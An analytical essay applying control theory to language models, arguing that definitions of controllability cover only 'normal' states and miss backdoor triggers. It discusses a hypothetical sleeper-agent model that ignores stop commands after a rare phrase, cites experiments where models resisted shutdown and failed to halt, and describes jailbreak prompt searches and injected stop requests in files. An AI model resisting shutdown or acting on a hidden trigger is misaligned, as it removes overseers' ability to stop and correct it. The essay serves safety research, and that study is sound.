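# Why control over a model's normal states leaves its abnormal states unaddressed

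## What are a model's states, and what does it mean to control them?

A large language model is a program that extends text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each new token based on the text so far. Companies run such models as agents, which write code and issue commands with little supervision, and one requirement for an agent is that it stops when told to. Requirements like this can be made precise using control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics for steering systems that change over time. In control theory, anyone who claims that a system is under control must also specify which of its possible conditions the claim covers.

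Suppose a model halts on a stop command in every test its developers run, but keeps working after the command if a certain rare phrase has already appeared in the conversation. The test results are accurate, but because none of the tests contains the phrase, the developers can't learn anything from them about conversations that contain it.

The case is invented, but each half of it has a real counterpart. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models that wrote normal text until a particular phrase appeared and then produced gibberish. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested stop commands by inserting a stop request partway through recordings of agents at work and recording what seven current models did next, 63,000 times in all. None of the seven complied in every scenario. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop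 in 0.9% of the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks run on a command line. That gap appeared without any trigger phrase, and someone who had seen only the first figure would probably have guessed the second wrong.

### States, inputs and disturbances

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time by a fixed rule. Its state is everything that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. For a boat on a river, the state is its position and velocity. Position alone isn't enough, because two boats at the same spot will be in different places a second later if one is drifting and the other is under full power.

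Whoever is trying to control the system is the operator, and the part of the input that the operator chooses is the control input: the rudder and the throttle. Wind and current make up the disturbance, the part the operator does not choose. Someone on the bank who can see where the boat is, but has no way to read its speed, sees an output. The sequence of states over time is a trajectory. In symbols,

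x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)) and y(t) = h(x(t)),

where x is the state, u the control input, d the disturbance and y the output. The rule f moves the system one step on, and h picks out what an observer gets to see.

Physics doesn't determine which inputs are controls and which are disturbances. For two aircraft that must not collide, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats one aircraft's input as the control and the other's as the disturbance, even though the second pilot may be flying sensibly.

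### The language model as a dynamical system

Language models fit this scheme well enough that there is a literature on the connection, which *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the context, meaning the sequence of tokens so far. At each step, either the model generates a token or somebody outside the model supplies one, and that token is added to the end of the sequence. The state therefore grows, whereas a boat's state always consists of the same few numbers. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a window of fixed length, which drops its oldest token when a new one enters.

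The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are part of the rule f. In a deployed model they stay fixed throughout a conversation. From the weights and the context the model computes its activations, which are intermediate numbers, and from these a probability for every possible next token. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) takes stored activations, rather than the text, as the state. With fixed weights this choice usually makes little difference, because the context determines the activations. But if a control method alters the activations directly, the context alone no longer determines them, so it is safest to count both as the state.

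The next token is then drawn at random from the probabilities. Nobody chooses the draw, so it counts as part of the disturbance, though a developer can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token.

The operator's instructions are control input, while the web pages, files and strangers' messages that also enter the context are disturbance. Both reach the model as text, and the wording does not settle which is which. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that agents read during a task, where the agent should carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests and Qwen for none. But with no way to check who had sent a request, Qwen also failed to stop for 47.5% of the genuine ones on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 4.0% for Gemini. In this experiment, the models that did well on one kind of request tended to do badly on the other.

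On this description, a stop command is just more tokens. *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls an instruction another consideration that the model weighs. It cites an experiment in which models resisted shutdown more often after Schlatter and colleagues moved the command from the user's message into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that are supposed to outrank anything the user types. Closing an account or cutting a connection instead acts on the conventional software that turns the model's output into actions, so it takes effect whatever the model writes. Someone can therefore still disconnect the model that ignores its stop command after a rare phrase, provided someone notices in time.

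The rare phrase also shows why the weights and the state need separate treatment. A backdoor is a behaviour stored in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. *ContextBench* (2025) includes a model whose trigger is instead a system log indicating that an audit is under way. The backdoor is in the weights during every conversation, but only a context with the trigger activates it, so reading even a million ordinary conversations would not reveal it.

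Retraining changes the weights and therefore f, so it produces a new system. That system may have lost the backdoor or gained another, so testers have to verify again whatever they had established about the old one.

### The power to steer

The reachable set of a starting state x₀ contains everything the system can get to from there under some allowed inputs. For outputs, and leaving the disturbance aside for a moment,

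R(x₀) = { y* : there exist a time t and inputs u(0), …, u(t−1) such that y(t) = y* }.

Controllability is the property that the control input can steer the system from any state in a given set A to any target in a given set B:

for every x₀ in A and every y* in B, y* is in R(x₀).

Published definitions differ in which sets they use for A and B, and the choice can change whether a model counts as controllable. If A is the set of conversations that the developers of the stop-command model tested, and B contains only the output "halt", the model is controllable from A to B. If A also includes one conversation in which the rare phrase has appeared and no wording of the command works, the same model is no longer controllable from A to B.

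### The assurance of avoiding failure

Someone who says a reactor is under control usually means that it will stay within safe limits, not that an engineer could steer it to any temperature. The definitions of these two properties differ in their quantifiers, the words "some" and "every".

Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* illustrates this with a simple example. A point moves to the right at constant speed, and the input moves it up or down at up to the same speed. The point is like a boat that the current carries downstream at one metre per second and that can move sideways at up to one metre per second. Suppose a rock four metres wide lies three metres ahead, centred on the boat's path. Some steering choices hit the rock, including not steering at all, but others avoid it, because the boat can move three metres sideways before it reaches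 the rock and needs to move only a little over two. If the rock is eight metres wide, no steering avoids it.

The boat is safe from the smaller rock if a friend is steering, because at least one input misses it. With an enemy steering, the boat would be safe only if every input missed the rock, and many inputs hit it.

Most systems worth worrying about have both on board. The operator chooses u, and wind, chance or an adversary chooses d. Let G be a set of targets and F the failure set, the states or outputs that must never occur. The two meanings of control are then:

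- power to steer: there is a u such that the system reaches G;
- assurance of avoidance: for every d there is a u such that the system never enters F.

For the second, Bansal and colleagues let d be a strategy, which may respond to each move of the control as the operator makes it but cannot depend on later moves. Otherwise the operator could see the whole disturbance before choosing a control, which no operator can do. Wind does not respond to a rudder, but one of the possible winds will be the worst for the steering the operator has chosen, and a guarantee has to hold against that wind too. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) and the rest of that literature use the term "backward reachable tube" for the set of starting states from which the worst disturbance forces a failure within the time considered, whatever the operator does.

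### Controllable by whom?

For a language model, the two meanings can differ sharply. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat controllability as something a user wants, the ability to get a text of a given length or formality from any starting point. Soatto and colleagues prove conditions for much the same property, argue that well-trained chatbots have it, and conclude that an adversary could steer such a bot towards any state. Their argument rests on a postulate about well-trained models that they call the most fragile element of their analysis. These views are compatible, because whether controllability is desirable depends on who writes the prompts. If prompting can produce every output, it can produce every output in the failure set, so controllability by prompts is a risk wherever strangers can write them. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that steers a model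 into doing what its developers trained it to refuse.

In experiments on models that are small by current standards, Bhargava and colleagues found prompts of four tokens or fewer that made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

Cheng and colleagues report that current models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks, meaning that some target cannot be reached from some starting point. This result is not reassuring, because the failure set may still be reachable. Even if an operator cannot reliably set the length of a reply, an adversary may be able to reliably obtain a forbidden reply.

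Avoidance requires a second input that the adversary does not control. Soatto and colleagues add one to their equation, a control that belongs to the bot or its designer, such as a reminder in the context to be nice. The adversary tries to bring the bot to a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the designer tries to maximize that number and disturb honest users as little as possible. Soatto and colleagues do not expect anyone to solve this problem for today's models without strong simplifying assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

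### Normal is not the same as safe

Nobody can check every context, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of a thousand tokens. Any definition, dataset or test therefore treats some states as ordinary operation. These are its normal states, and all others are abnormal. An analyst chooses where to draw the line, and no fact about the model determines it. For example, a conversation in Old Norse is abnormal for a suite of coding tests but normal for a translation service.

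The distinction between normal and abnormal states need not match the one between harmless and harmful. Soatto and colleagues restrict most of their analysis to "meaningful" sentences, which they define as whatever one can piece together from text on the Internet. These include toxic sentences, so a vicious insult is a normal state by that standard. The gibberish from Anthropic's poisoned models is abnormal, but it is a nuisance at worst.

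Soatto and colleagues give a reason to think that making the two lines coincide by removing everything toxic from the normal set would backfire, at least when the normal set is also the training set. They compare a bot trained on both toxic and tame sentences with one trained only on tame sentences. The second is worse at recognising toxicity, so an adversary has more ways to evade its detection and needs, on average, at most as many turns to bring it to a toxic state as with the first. The argument makes the idealised assumption of unlimited training data, but the mechanism is plausible.

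The stop-command model is a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a trigger occurs and then behaves harmfully. If its normal states are the ones its developers tested, then all of them are safe, and the harm occurs only in abnormal states. Running more tests from the same collection would only confirm that the normal states are safe.

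## How do existing definitions of control leave abnormal states out?

The developers of the stop-command model unintentionally chose its normal states when they wrote some tests and not others. Anyone who publishes a definition of control makes the same choice in writing, often in a single clause. We can find that clause by checking how the definition classes the stop-command model, which fails only after a rare phrase. A definition that covers abnormal states should class the model as not under control, so one that classes it as under control must leave out some conversations.

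### Text that somebody could have written

Soatto and colleagues apply their definition only to the sentences they call meaningful. In symbols, if I is the collection of all sentence segments on the Internet and σ(I) is everything one can make from them by joining, completing and cutting, a set of complete sentences M is meaningful if

M ⊆ σ(I).

The requirement that a sentence be meaningful excludes only random strings of tokens. A meaningful sentence can be false or contradict itself, as long as somebody could have typed and posted it. But almost all of the 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible thousand-token sequences are random strings.

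Soatto and colleagues do not settle how long a segment has to be. They point out that it cannot be a single token, since joining single tokens gives every possible string and the definition would then exclude nothing. But segments of two or three tokens would still let in a lot of nonsense, so the position of the boundary depends on a segment length that nobody has fixed.

They call a model well-trained if there is a threshold θ > 0 such that every sentence the model generates with probability θ or more is meaningful. Taken literally, this definition includes any model that samples its tokens at random, because θ can be set so high that no sentence qualifies. They mean a model that puts most of its probability on meaningful text.

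Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is a starting token from which the model almost surely produces that sentence in finitely many steps. This definition does not require the model to be able to produce gibberish. The stop-command model also needs only one starting token that leads to "halt" to meet the definition for that sentence. For chatbots, Soatto and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the user must be able to bring about any desired last ℓ tokens of the context from any context, though they again limit their analysis to meaningful ones.

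They prove two theorems about the stricter version. Suppose the last ℓ tokens are controllable, and hold the last ℓ − 2 tokens of the context fixed. Then, for any token in the vocabulary, some choice of the earlier tokens makes it come next. In other words, the map from the earlier tokens to the next one is surjective.

Surjectivity is necessary but may not be sufficient. It is sufficient that, with all other tokens held fixed, the map from the token at a particular position to the next token is a bijection, meaning that each choice of token gives a different next token and every next token occurs. The last ℓ tokens are then controllable, and a user can work backwards from the token they want to the token they have to type.

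Real models are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, since changing one word in a long text often leaves the next token unchanged. Soatto and colleagues rely instead on the postulate they call fragile, that a well-trained model is effectively a bijection between meanings, where a meaning is a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. For arbitrary strings they postulate only surjectivity, so outside the meaningful set they do not assume the property that would give control. Even inside that set, it is not obvious how to connect the theorem, which is about single tokens, to the postulate, which is about whole meanings.

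They acknowledge that a bot that receives gibberish "operates out of distribution, which does not allow predicting the reachable set". Without that prediction, no one can show that the failure set lies outside the reachable set.

They set gibberish aside on the grounds that a model will practically never reach it. When a model samples its own continuations, the probability of any particular string shrinks as the string gets longer, and for random collections of tokens it is effectively zero. This is a good argument when the model generates all the text, but in a conversation somebody else writes half the turns. A particular string of ten tokens has probability 10⁻⁴⁰ if each token is picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, but it is certain to appear if a user types it. An adversary chooses inputs for their effect, however improbable they are.

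Soatto and colleagues partly concede this. They note that if inputs can be arbitrary, an adversary could in theory extract the model's weights, and they conclude that safe operation needs safeguards on the input as well as the output. The strings their definition of controllability leaves out are therefore among those they would want a designer to guard against.

Toxic sentences, by contrast, count as meaningful. The definition therefore takes in the harmful reply and may leave out the prompt that produced it.

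Later work has kept much of this framing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists two weaknesses of the result: the probability of reaching a given state may be negligible in practice, and the analysis does not capture chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The first objection is fair if the aim is to steer a model somewhere useful, but it should not reassure anyone worried about an adversary. Leaving out chain-of-thought matters more now than it did in 2023, because an agent's own reasoning can fill much of its context. Nosrati and colleagues describe one aim of the field as steering models away from undesired meanings, an aim that is hard to apply to a state that has no meaning.

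### Every string in principle, a dataset in practice

Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction. By ruling out unusual inputs and outputs, they argue, it makes the results hard to use for understanding real systems. Their own state space is V*, the set of all token strings of any length. A model is output controllable if

for every x₀ in V*, R(x₀) = V*,

not counting the trivial case in which the operator simply types out the desired output. No state is abnormal under this definition. The stop-command model fails it, as it should, because there is a starting string from which no prompt leads to "halt".

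The trouble is that nobody can check the condition, since V* is far too large. For experiments Bhargava and colleagues replace it with a statistical measure. Take a dataset D of pairs, each consisting of a starting string x₀ and a target output y. A model is k-ε controllable with respect to D if

Pr{ y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) } ≤ ε for a pair (x₀, y) drawn from D,

where Rᵏ(x₀) contains the outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach. For example, a model is 10-0.03 controllable if ten tokens are enough for at least 97% of the pairs. With the dataset, the normal states are back. If one starting string in a thousand contains the rare phrase, the stop-command model scores ε = 0.001 on the target "halt", and if none does, it scores a perfect zero.

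Bhargava and colleagues' own experiments show how much the choice of dataset matters. The starting strings came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the target was always a single token. They placed a prompt, which did not have to make sense, in front of each string and searched for wording that would make the target the model's most likely next token. For prompts of four tokens or more, they searched with greedy coordinate gradient, a method that Zou and colleagues had used to generate jailbreaks.

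In the main test, on 5,000 strings of 8 to 32 tokens, the target was the word that came next in the article. Prompts of at most ten tokens reached it more than 97% of the time on all three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, the success rate was at least 85%. When Bhargava and colleagues picked targets evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the success rate on Falcon-7b was 46.43%. With the same limit on prompt length, Falcon-7b therefore has an ε of about 0.03 or about 0.54, depending on which targets are in the dataset.

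The last of these tests also bears on the argument that improbable text can be ignored. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low probability does not guarantee that an output is unreachable. One clear case is enough to refute such a guarantee, though their evidence covers only single tokens on models from 2023.

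The search found no prompt for 53.57% of targets, but such prompts may still exist, so the experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set. A developer who wants to know what prompting can achieve can treat this bound as a cautious estimate. Relying on it to keep an output out of reach is dangerous, because it may omit outputs that some prompt can produce. That purpose requires an upper bound.

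Bhargava and colleagues do prove an upper bound, for a single self-attention layer, the component in which a model's representations of different tokens exchange information. Let zᵢ be the layer's output at position i when it receives only the fixed text, and let zᵢ⊥ be the part of zᵢ at right angles to the target output. No prompt of k tokens can produce the target if, at any position,

‖zᵢ⊥‖ > k γᵢ.

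The number γᵢ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and a cap on the size of the token representations. Roughly, each prompt token can push the output sideways by at most γᵢ, so k tokens cannot cancel a deviation larger than kγᵢ. This result doesn't depend on a dataset and holds for every prompt within the cap, including gibberish. A guarantee of avoidance requires this kind of result. But a language model stacks many such layers with other operations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues leave extending the result to the full stack as an open problem.

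Even the full definition over V* leaves out text added by anyone other than the operator and the model. The operator decides at every step whether to write or to let the model write, and Bhargava and colleagues also remove the randomness of sampling for their analysis. The state space contains every string, so the starting string can include a web page with hostile instructions, but a third party cannot add that page partway through.

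### Outcomes too rare to count

Cheng and colleagues begin with the usual definition, on which an outcome is reachable if some input leads to it. To measure this, they have the analyst choose a probability distribution over starting states, another over inputs, and a rule for scoring the result, such as by its length or formality. They then sample and count an outcome as reachable if it occurs with probability at least p. They discard rarer outcomes as negligible, even if some input leads to them.

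In exchange they get a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the model's internals. An outcome with probability p or more fails to appear in m independent samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. If there are N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any that are this common is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ it is enough to take

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

When dividing outcomes finely would take too many samples, Cheng and colleagues suggest using only two categories, safe and unsafe, so that N = 2. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.025)/log(0.95), or 72 samples. If at least one sampled input in twenty leads to an unsafe reply, 72 samples have at least a 95% chance of producing an unsafe reply. This is a good test for common faults, and it needs few samples.

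For an unsafe reply that occurs once in a million inputs, the same formula gives about 3.7 million samples, since the number grows roughly as 1/p. A large company could afford to collect that many. But if the input distribution never produces the rare phrase, p is zero and no number of samples is enough.

Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. This is true if "unreachable" means that inputs drawn from the sampled distribution reach the target with probability less than p. Under their initial definition, however, a target is reachable even if only one input in a billion reaches it.

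They also relax the requirement on starting states. An outcome belongs to the α-controllable set if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting states. Their illustration has four possible openings to a conversation, and sentences of two, three, five and eight words are each reachable from three of the four. With α = 0.25, all four lengths count as controllable. Their experiments use α = 0.1, so an outcome can be unreachable from one starting state in ten and still count. If the rare phrase appears in one conversation in a thousand, the stop-command model is well within that limit.

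Even with these allowances, the models had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues asked three models with three or four billion parameters to write a story at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the user told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave its score. Without worked examples in the request, none of the three covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

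Success at one task did not predict success at another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, between two and ten letters, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range, compared with 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 61% for Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B tended to produce stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B had a high average accuracy but did not count as controllable, because a model can have a high average over many starts and still fail from some of them.

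Larger models did better. In the Qwen family, the share of formality levels that models could reach rose steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Today's leading models are much more capable and are unlikely to have the same trouble with word lengths.

Scale does not remove the other limit of these experiments, that every conversation began harmlessly. The starting states were openers written by another language model and unrelated to the task. Wolf and colleagues found that a model takes longer to steer when the earlier text conflicts with the request, and Cheng and colleagues note that their choice of openers avoids this difficulty. The fragility that Cheng and colleagues report is therefore all among normal states.

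They also say that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of inputs or starting points, and that the analyst is responsible for choosing a suitable one. They mention estimating what adversarial inputs can reach as one future use. This would require specifying a distribution of adversarial inputs, which an adversary would not have to follow.

### States that a designer can list

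The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat control as a matter of design in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification for organisations that build or use AI. In the specification, a state is one of several stages or phases of operation, so a designer sorts a continuous range of internal conditions into a short list of states, such as filling, washing and spinning for a washing machine.

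ISO/IEC recommend that every state on the list be "meaningful to the system's business logic" and last long enough to be tested. Qualified people should be able to observe it, for instance through logs, and a set of defined operations should lead into it. This advice is sensible for simple machines such as washing machines, but it would exclude a state called "has read the rare phrase", because that state means nothing to the business and no defined operation leads into it. The phrase may well be in the logs, but nobody who reads them knows that it matters.

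ISO/IEC do, however, go further than the three control-theoretic definitions by naming the states in which control breaks down. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including "uncertain" states, so anyone who calls a state safe has to show that it is. Because the definition includes the words "leads to", a state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong, which is close to the idea behind the backward reachable tube. An "out of control" state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions, for example because of a broken connection or a security problem.

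The difficulty lies in ISO/IEC's requirements for controllability. The system must be able to represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. A system in an out of control state fails the requirement to execute instructions by definition. A system in an uncertain state, which ISO/IEC do not define separately, presumably fails the requirement to represent its states, because a controller who cannot tell whether a state is safe does not know which instruction to give.

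ISO/IEC do not specify which states the two requirements apply to. If they apply to every state, a single out-of-control state makes a system uncontrollable, and nobody could show that a large language model has none. If they apply only to the listed states, the stop-command model is controllable, because its list contains only "working" and "halted" and the command moves it from one to the other in every test. The advice on how to draw up the list suggests that the requirements apply only to the listed states.

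On either reading, the specification would help with the stop-command model because ISO/IEC hold that an AI system does not control itself and treat the equipment that provides control as a separate system. A switch that cuts the model's connection belongs to that separate system, so the requirement to execute instructions can still be met when the rare phrase appears.

### Disturbances that somebody thought plausible

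In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control by what people can get done, whether or not they can direct an AI. A person, company or government is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody is in control of the sunrise. Under this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

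To achieve its goals, a system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs what the cybernetician Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances its environment produces. A heating system that can only cope with mild winters lacks the variety for a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses a system can make from those it will actually use. For example, if the owner has capped the heating at half power to save fuel, the house will go cold in a storm that the boiler could have handled. Similarly, the operator of the stop-command model has a working switch but nothing to prompt them to use it.

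Chin and colleagues summarize requisite variety as the condition that for any plausible state of the environment, there is an appropriate action that helps to achieve the goal. The assurance of avoidance has the same order of quantifiers, since it requires that for every disturbance there is some control. Soatto and colleagues, Bhargava and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues don't include a disturbance that somebody else chooses in their definitions of controllability, so in this respect Chin and colleagues are closer to what safety requires.

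But the sentence also includes the word "plausible", in brackets, which lets the definition leave out abnormal states, as "meaningful" does for Soatto and colleagues. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" to whoever sets the goal. One of their examples of a legitimate goal is to arrive at a destination barring extraordinary circumstances, which are abnormal states. They acknowledge that no system will in practice have enough variety to counteract everything its environment can produce, and that absolute control is therefore impossible.

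Past records can help us judge what weather is plausible. Such judgements are much less reliable with an adversary, because any particular string of gibberish seems implausible until someone sends it. Disturbances that are plausible individually can also be overwhelming when combined. Chin and colleagues mention a company that can answer one request for information within the legal deadline but not a thousand that arrive at once.

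Calling a disturbance plausible also doesn't help if the system has no response to it. It is foreseeable that people will sometimes cross a road away from a crosswalk. Elaine Herzberg was doing so in Arizona in 2018 when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed her. Chin and colleagues recount that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or to predict her path.

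Of these definitions, only the full version by Bhargava and colleagues includes every state, but it has no adversary. The table shows which states each definition includes and how the stop-command model fares under it.

| Definition | States it covers | What draws the line | Does the stop-command model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soatto and colleagues | Sentences composed from Internet text | The words "every meaningful sentence" | Yes for the target "halt"; in the stricter version for chatbots, only if the phrase is gibberish |
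| Bhargava and colleagues, output controllability | All token strings | Nothing | No |
| Bhargava and colleagues, k-ε controllability | Pairs of starts and targets in a dataset | The choice of dataset and the tolerated share ε | Yes, if the phrase is absent from the dataset or rare enough in it |
| Cheng and colleagues | Starts and inputs from chosen distributions | The distributions, the threshold p and the share α | Yes, if the phrase is rare enough among the starts |
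| ISO/IEC | States on the designer's list | The advice that states be meaningful, testable, observable and open to defined entry | Yes, if the requirements apply only to listed states |
| Chin and colleagues | Plausible states of the environment | The word "plausible" | Only if nobody considers the phrase plausible |

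## Why does control over normal states not extend to abnormal ones?

The stop-command model meets most of these definitions, and its developers might think that is good enough. If the model only ever enters states that a definition covers, its behavior in other states doesn't matter. This inference is valid, but it needs two further premises, neither of which follows from the tests.

### From a set of states to a whole life

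Let N be the set of normal states, and suppose the operator can stop the system from every state in N. To conclude that the operator can stop it at any time, we also need:

- a starting premise: x(0) is in N;
- an invariance premise: if x is in N, then f(x, u, d) is in N for every control u the operator may use and every disturbance d that can occur.

The system starts in N and each step keeps it there, so by induction it is always in N and the operator can stop it at any point. A set that satisfies the invariance premise is called an invariant set. Strictly, it would be enough for the operator to always have, and use, some u that keeps the system in N.

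The invariance premise covers every input that can occur, but testers mostly use ordinary ones. If N is invariant only under ordinary inputs, the conclusion holds only until the first unusual input arrives. It doesn't resume later, because nothing in the guarantee implies that the system returns to N. The stop command must also work when an unusual input arrives on the same turn.

The starting premise can also fail, but it is easier to secure than the invariance premise. If an agent resumes a job from saved notes that contain the rare phrase, its first state is abnormal. The operator can fix this by discarding the notes and starting again. The invariance premise has no such remedy because it concerns inputs that have not arrived yet.

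### A ball in a dip

A system with a single number as its state shows how much can be hidden outside N. Let

x′ = −x + x³ + u,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes and u is the operator's push. This describes a ball in a dip between two hilltops, one at 1 and the other at −1, with so much friction that the ball stops as soon as nothing pushes it.

Without any push, the ball rolls back to 0 from anywhere between the hilltops, because −x outweighs x³ there. Beyond the hilltops, x³ outweighs −x and the ball rolls away from 0. The region of attraction of 0, the set of states from which the system returns to 0 by itself, is therefore the interval (−1, 1). From 1.1, the ball reaches infinity in about 0.88 units of time.

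Suppose the operator can push with a force of at most 0.2 in either direction. When the ball is to the right of 0, the best push is −0.2, which brings it back as long as x³ − x < 0.2, or up to about x = 1.09. So the operator can bring back a ball at 1.05, which would not have returned by itself, but not one at 1.1.

Suppose someone else also pushes the ball to the right with a steady force d. The dip's pull back is strongest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where it equals 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). Adding the operator's 0.2 gives 0.585. If d exceeds this total, the ball goes over the hilltop whatever the operator does.

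Testers who start the ball within 0.1 of the bottom and push it gently will see none of this. At x = 0.1, the ball moves back at a speed of 0.099. Under the rule x′ = −x − x³ + u, it would move back at 0.101, and that system has no hilltops and recovers from every starting point. A careful measurement would distinguish these two rules. But a third rule could match the first exactly up to x = 0.5 and differ only beyond it, and no measurement within that range could distinguish them.

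Even a test that includes a dangerous push can miss the danger if it ends too early. With a push of 0.6 against full control, the ball has reached only 0.59 after ten units of time and is hardly moving. A tester who stopped there would probably conclude that it had settled, but it crosses the hilltop at around 17 units.

The argument does hold if we know enough about the pushes. Let N be the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. At its edge, the dip pulls the ball back with a force of 0.375 and the operator can add 0.2, so the operator can keep the ball in N forever as long as no outside push exceeds 0.575. Experiments on the ball can't establish that the pushes stay within this limit, so someone has to study what causes them.

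### A model with five states

A language model moves in discrete turns, so a finite machine is a closer comparison. This one has five states:

- A: the model is answering an ordinary request;
- R: it is refusing a harmful one;
- B: its backdoor is active;
- S: it has stopped, permanently;
- F: it has failed, and nothing after that matters.

On each turn, the operator chooses to continue or stop, and the input from outside is an ordinary request, a harmful request or the trigger. The table shows the result of each combination.

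| Current state | Operator stops | Continues, ordinary request | Continues, harmful request | Continues, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | A | R | B |
| R | S | A | R | B |
| B | F | F | F | F |
| S | S | S | S | S |

Let the normal states be A, R and S. The operator can stop the model when it is in A or R, whatever input arrives on the same turn, and in S the model has already stopped. The operator can therefore stop the model from every normal state. If only ordinary and harmful requests arrive from outside, the normal set is also invariant, meaning that a model that starts in it never leaves.

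With the trigger, the normal set is no longer invariant. One turn takes the model from A to B, and the next takes it to F even if the operator gives the stop command immediately. (The machine has no external switch, or has one that acts too late.) If the model starts in B because the trigger was in its context from the beginning, the operator never has a useful turn.

The claim about normal states is true but has no bearing on B. If we change the row for B so that the stop command leads to S, the rows for A and R stay the same, and every test without the trigger gives the same result on both machines. Developers therefore cannot tell which machine they have built, however many of these tests they run. An operator who cannot recognise the trigger can be sure of avoiding B only by stopping the model on the first turn, before it can do anything useful.

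### Does a corrigible model stay corrigible?

Some researchers hope that AI systems will return to corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, as a ball in a dip rolls back to the bottom without help. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano uses the term broadly to include helping people find and fix the AI's mistakes, keeping them informed about its behaviour and leaving them in effective control. He argues that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction, so developers only have to get an AI close enough and it will move the rest of the way itself.

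In this argument, the state is the AI itself, including its weights, and a step is the training or design of its successor. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so any error in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent wants successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it knows the overseer would like that approximation to improve. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas others imagine them on a balance beam. He also describes the hope as preserving an inductive invariant, which is the invariance premise applied to generations of AI systems.

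Christiano's claim holds only if the walkers do not jump to a completely different part of the landscape, and he grants that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it fall. He says that his discussion applies mostly to the training distribution, and that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection against failures of robustness. Citing the basin as a reason not to worry about rare triggers therefore goes well beyond what he claims.

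The stop-command model accepts correction in every conversation its developers have seen, so they would place it inside the basin. By Christiano's definition, however, it is outside, because it does not keep them informed. The claim about the basin therefore still holds, but the developers cannot tell whether their model meets its starting premise. Movement towards the centre also depends on correction, and nobody corrects a fault that neither the developers nor the model has noticed.

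Other writers doubt that a nearly corrigible AI would be pulled toward corrigibility. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, so an AI that narrowly missed the target would move away from it. Christiano concedes something similar about an AI that is corrigible only as a means to an end, since a slight divergence from its overseer's values would make the two adversaries. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a construction that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one, using the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. This may well make the target easier to specify, but it doesn't settle whether a trained network has that goal in every context.

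Proofs of corrigibility have the same gap. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model in which an AI acts on a person's behalf while learning what the person wants. An AI in this model is provably corrigible under a list of assumptions, some of which differ from those people tend to make about advanced AI. These assumptions define the set of normal states, and the proof applies only while the real system satisfies them.

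Wei Dai raises a different problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The overseer's preferences may be distorted, for example by an ideology or a preference for advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI would then act on those distorted preferences, unless there is also a basin of attraction around the values the overseer ought to have. Dai adds that such a basin would help rival approaches too, so corrigibility would lose its special advantage.

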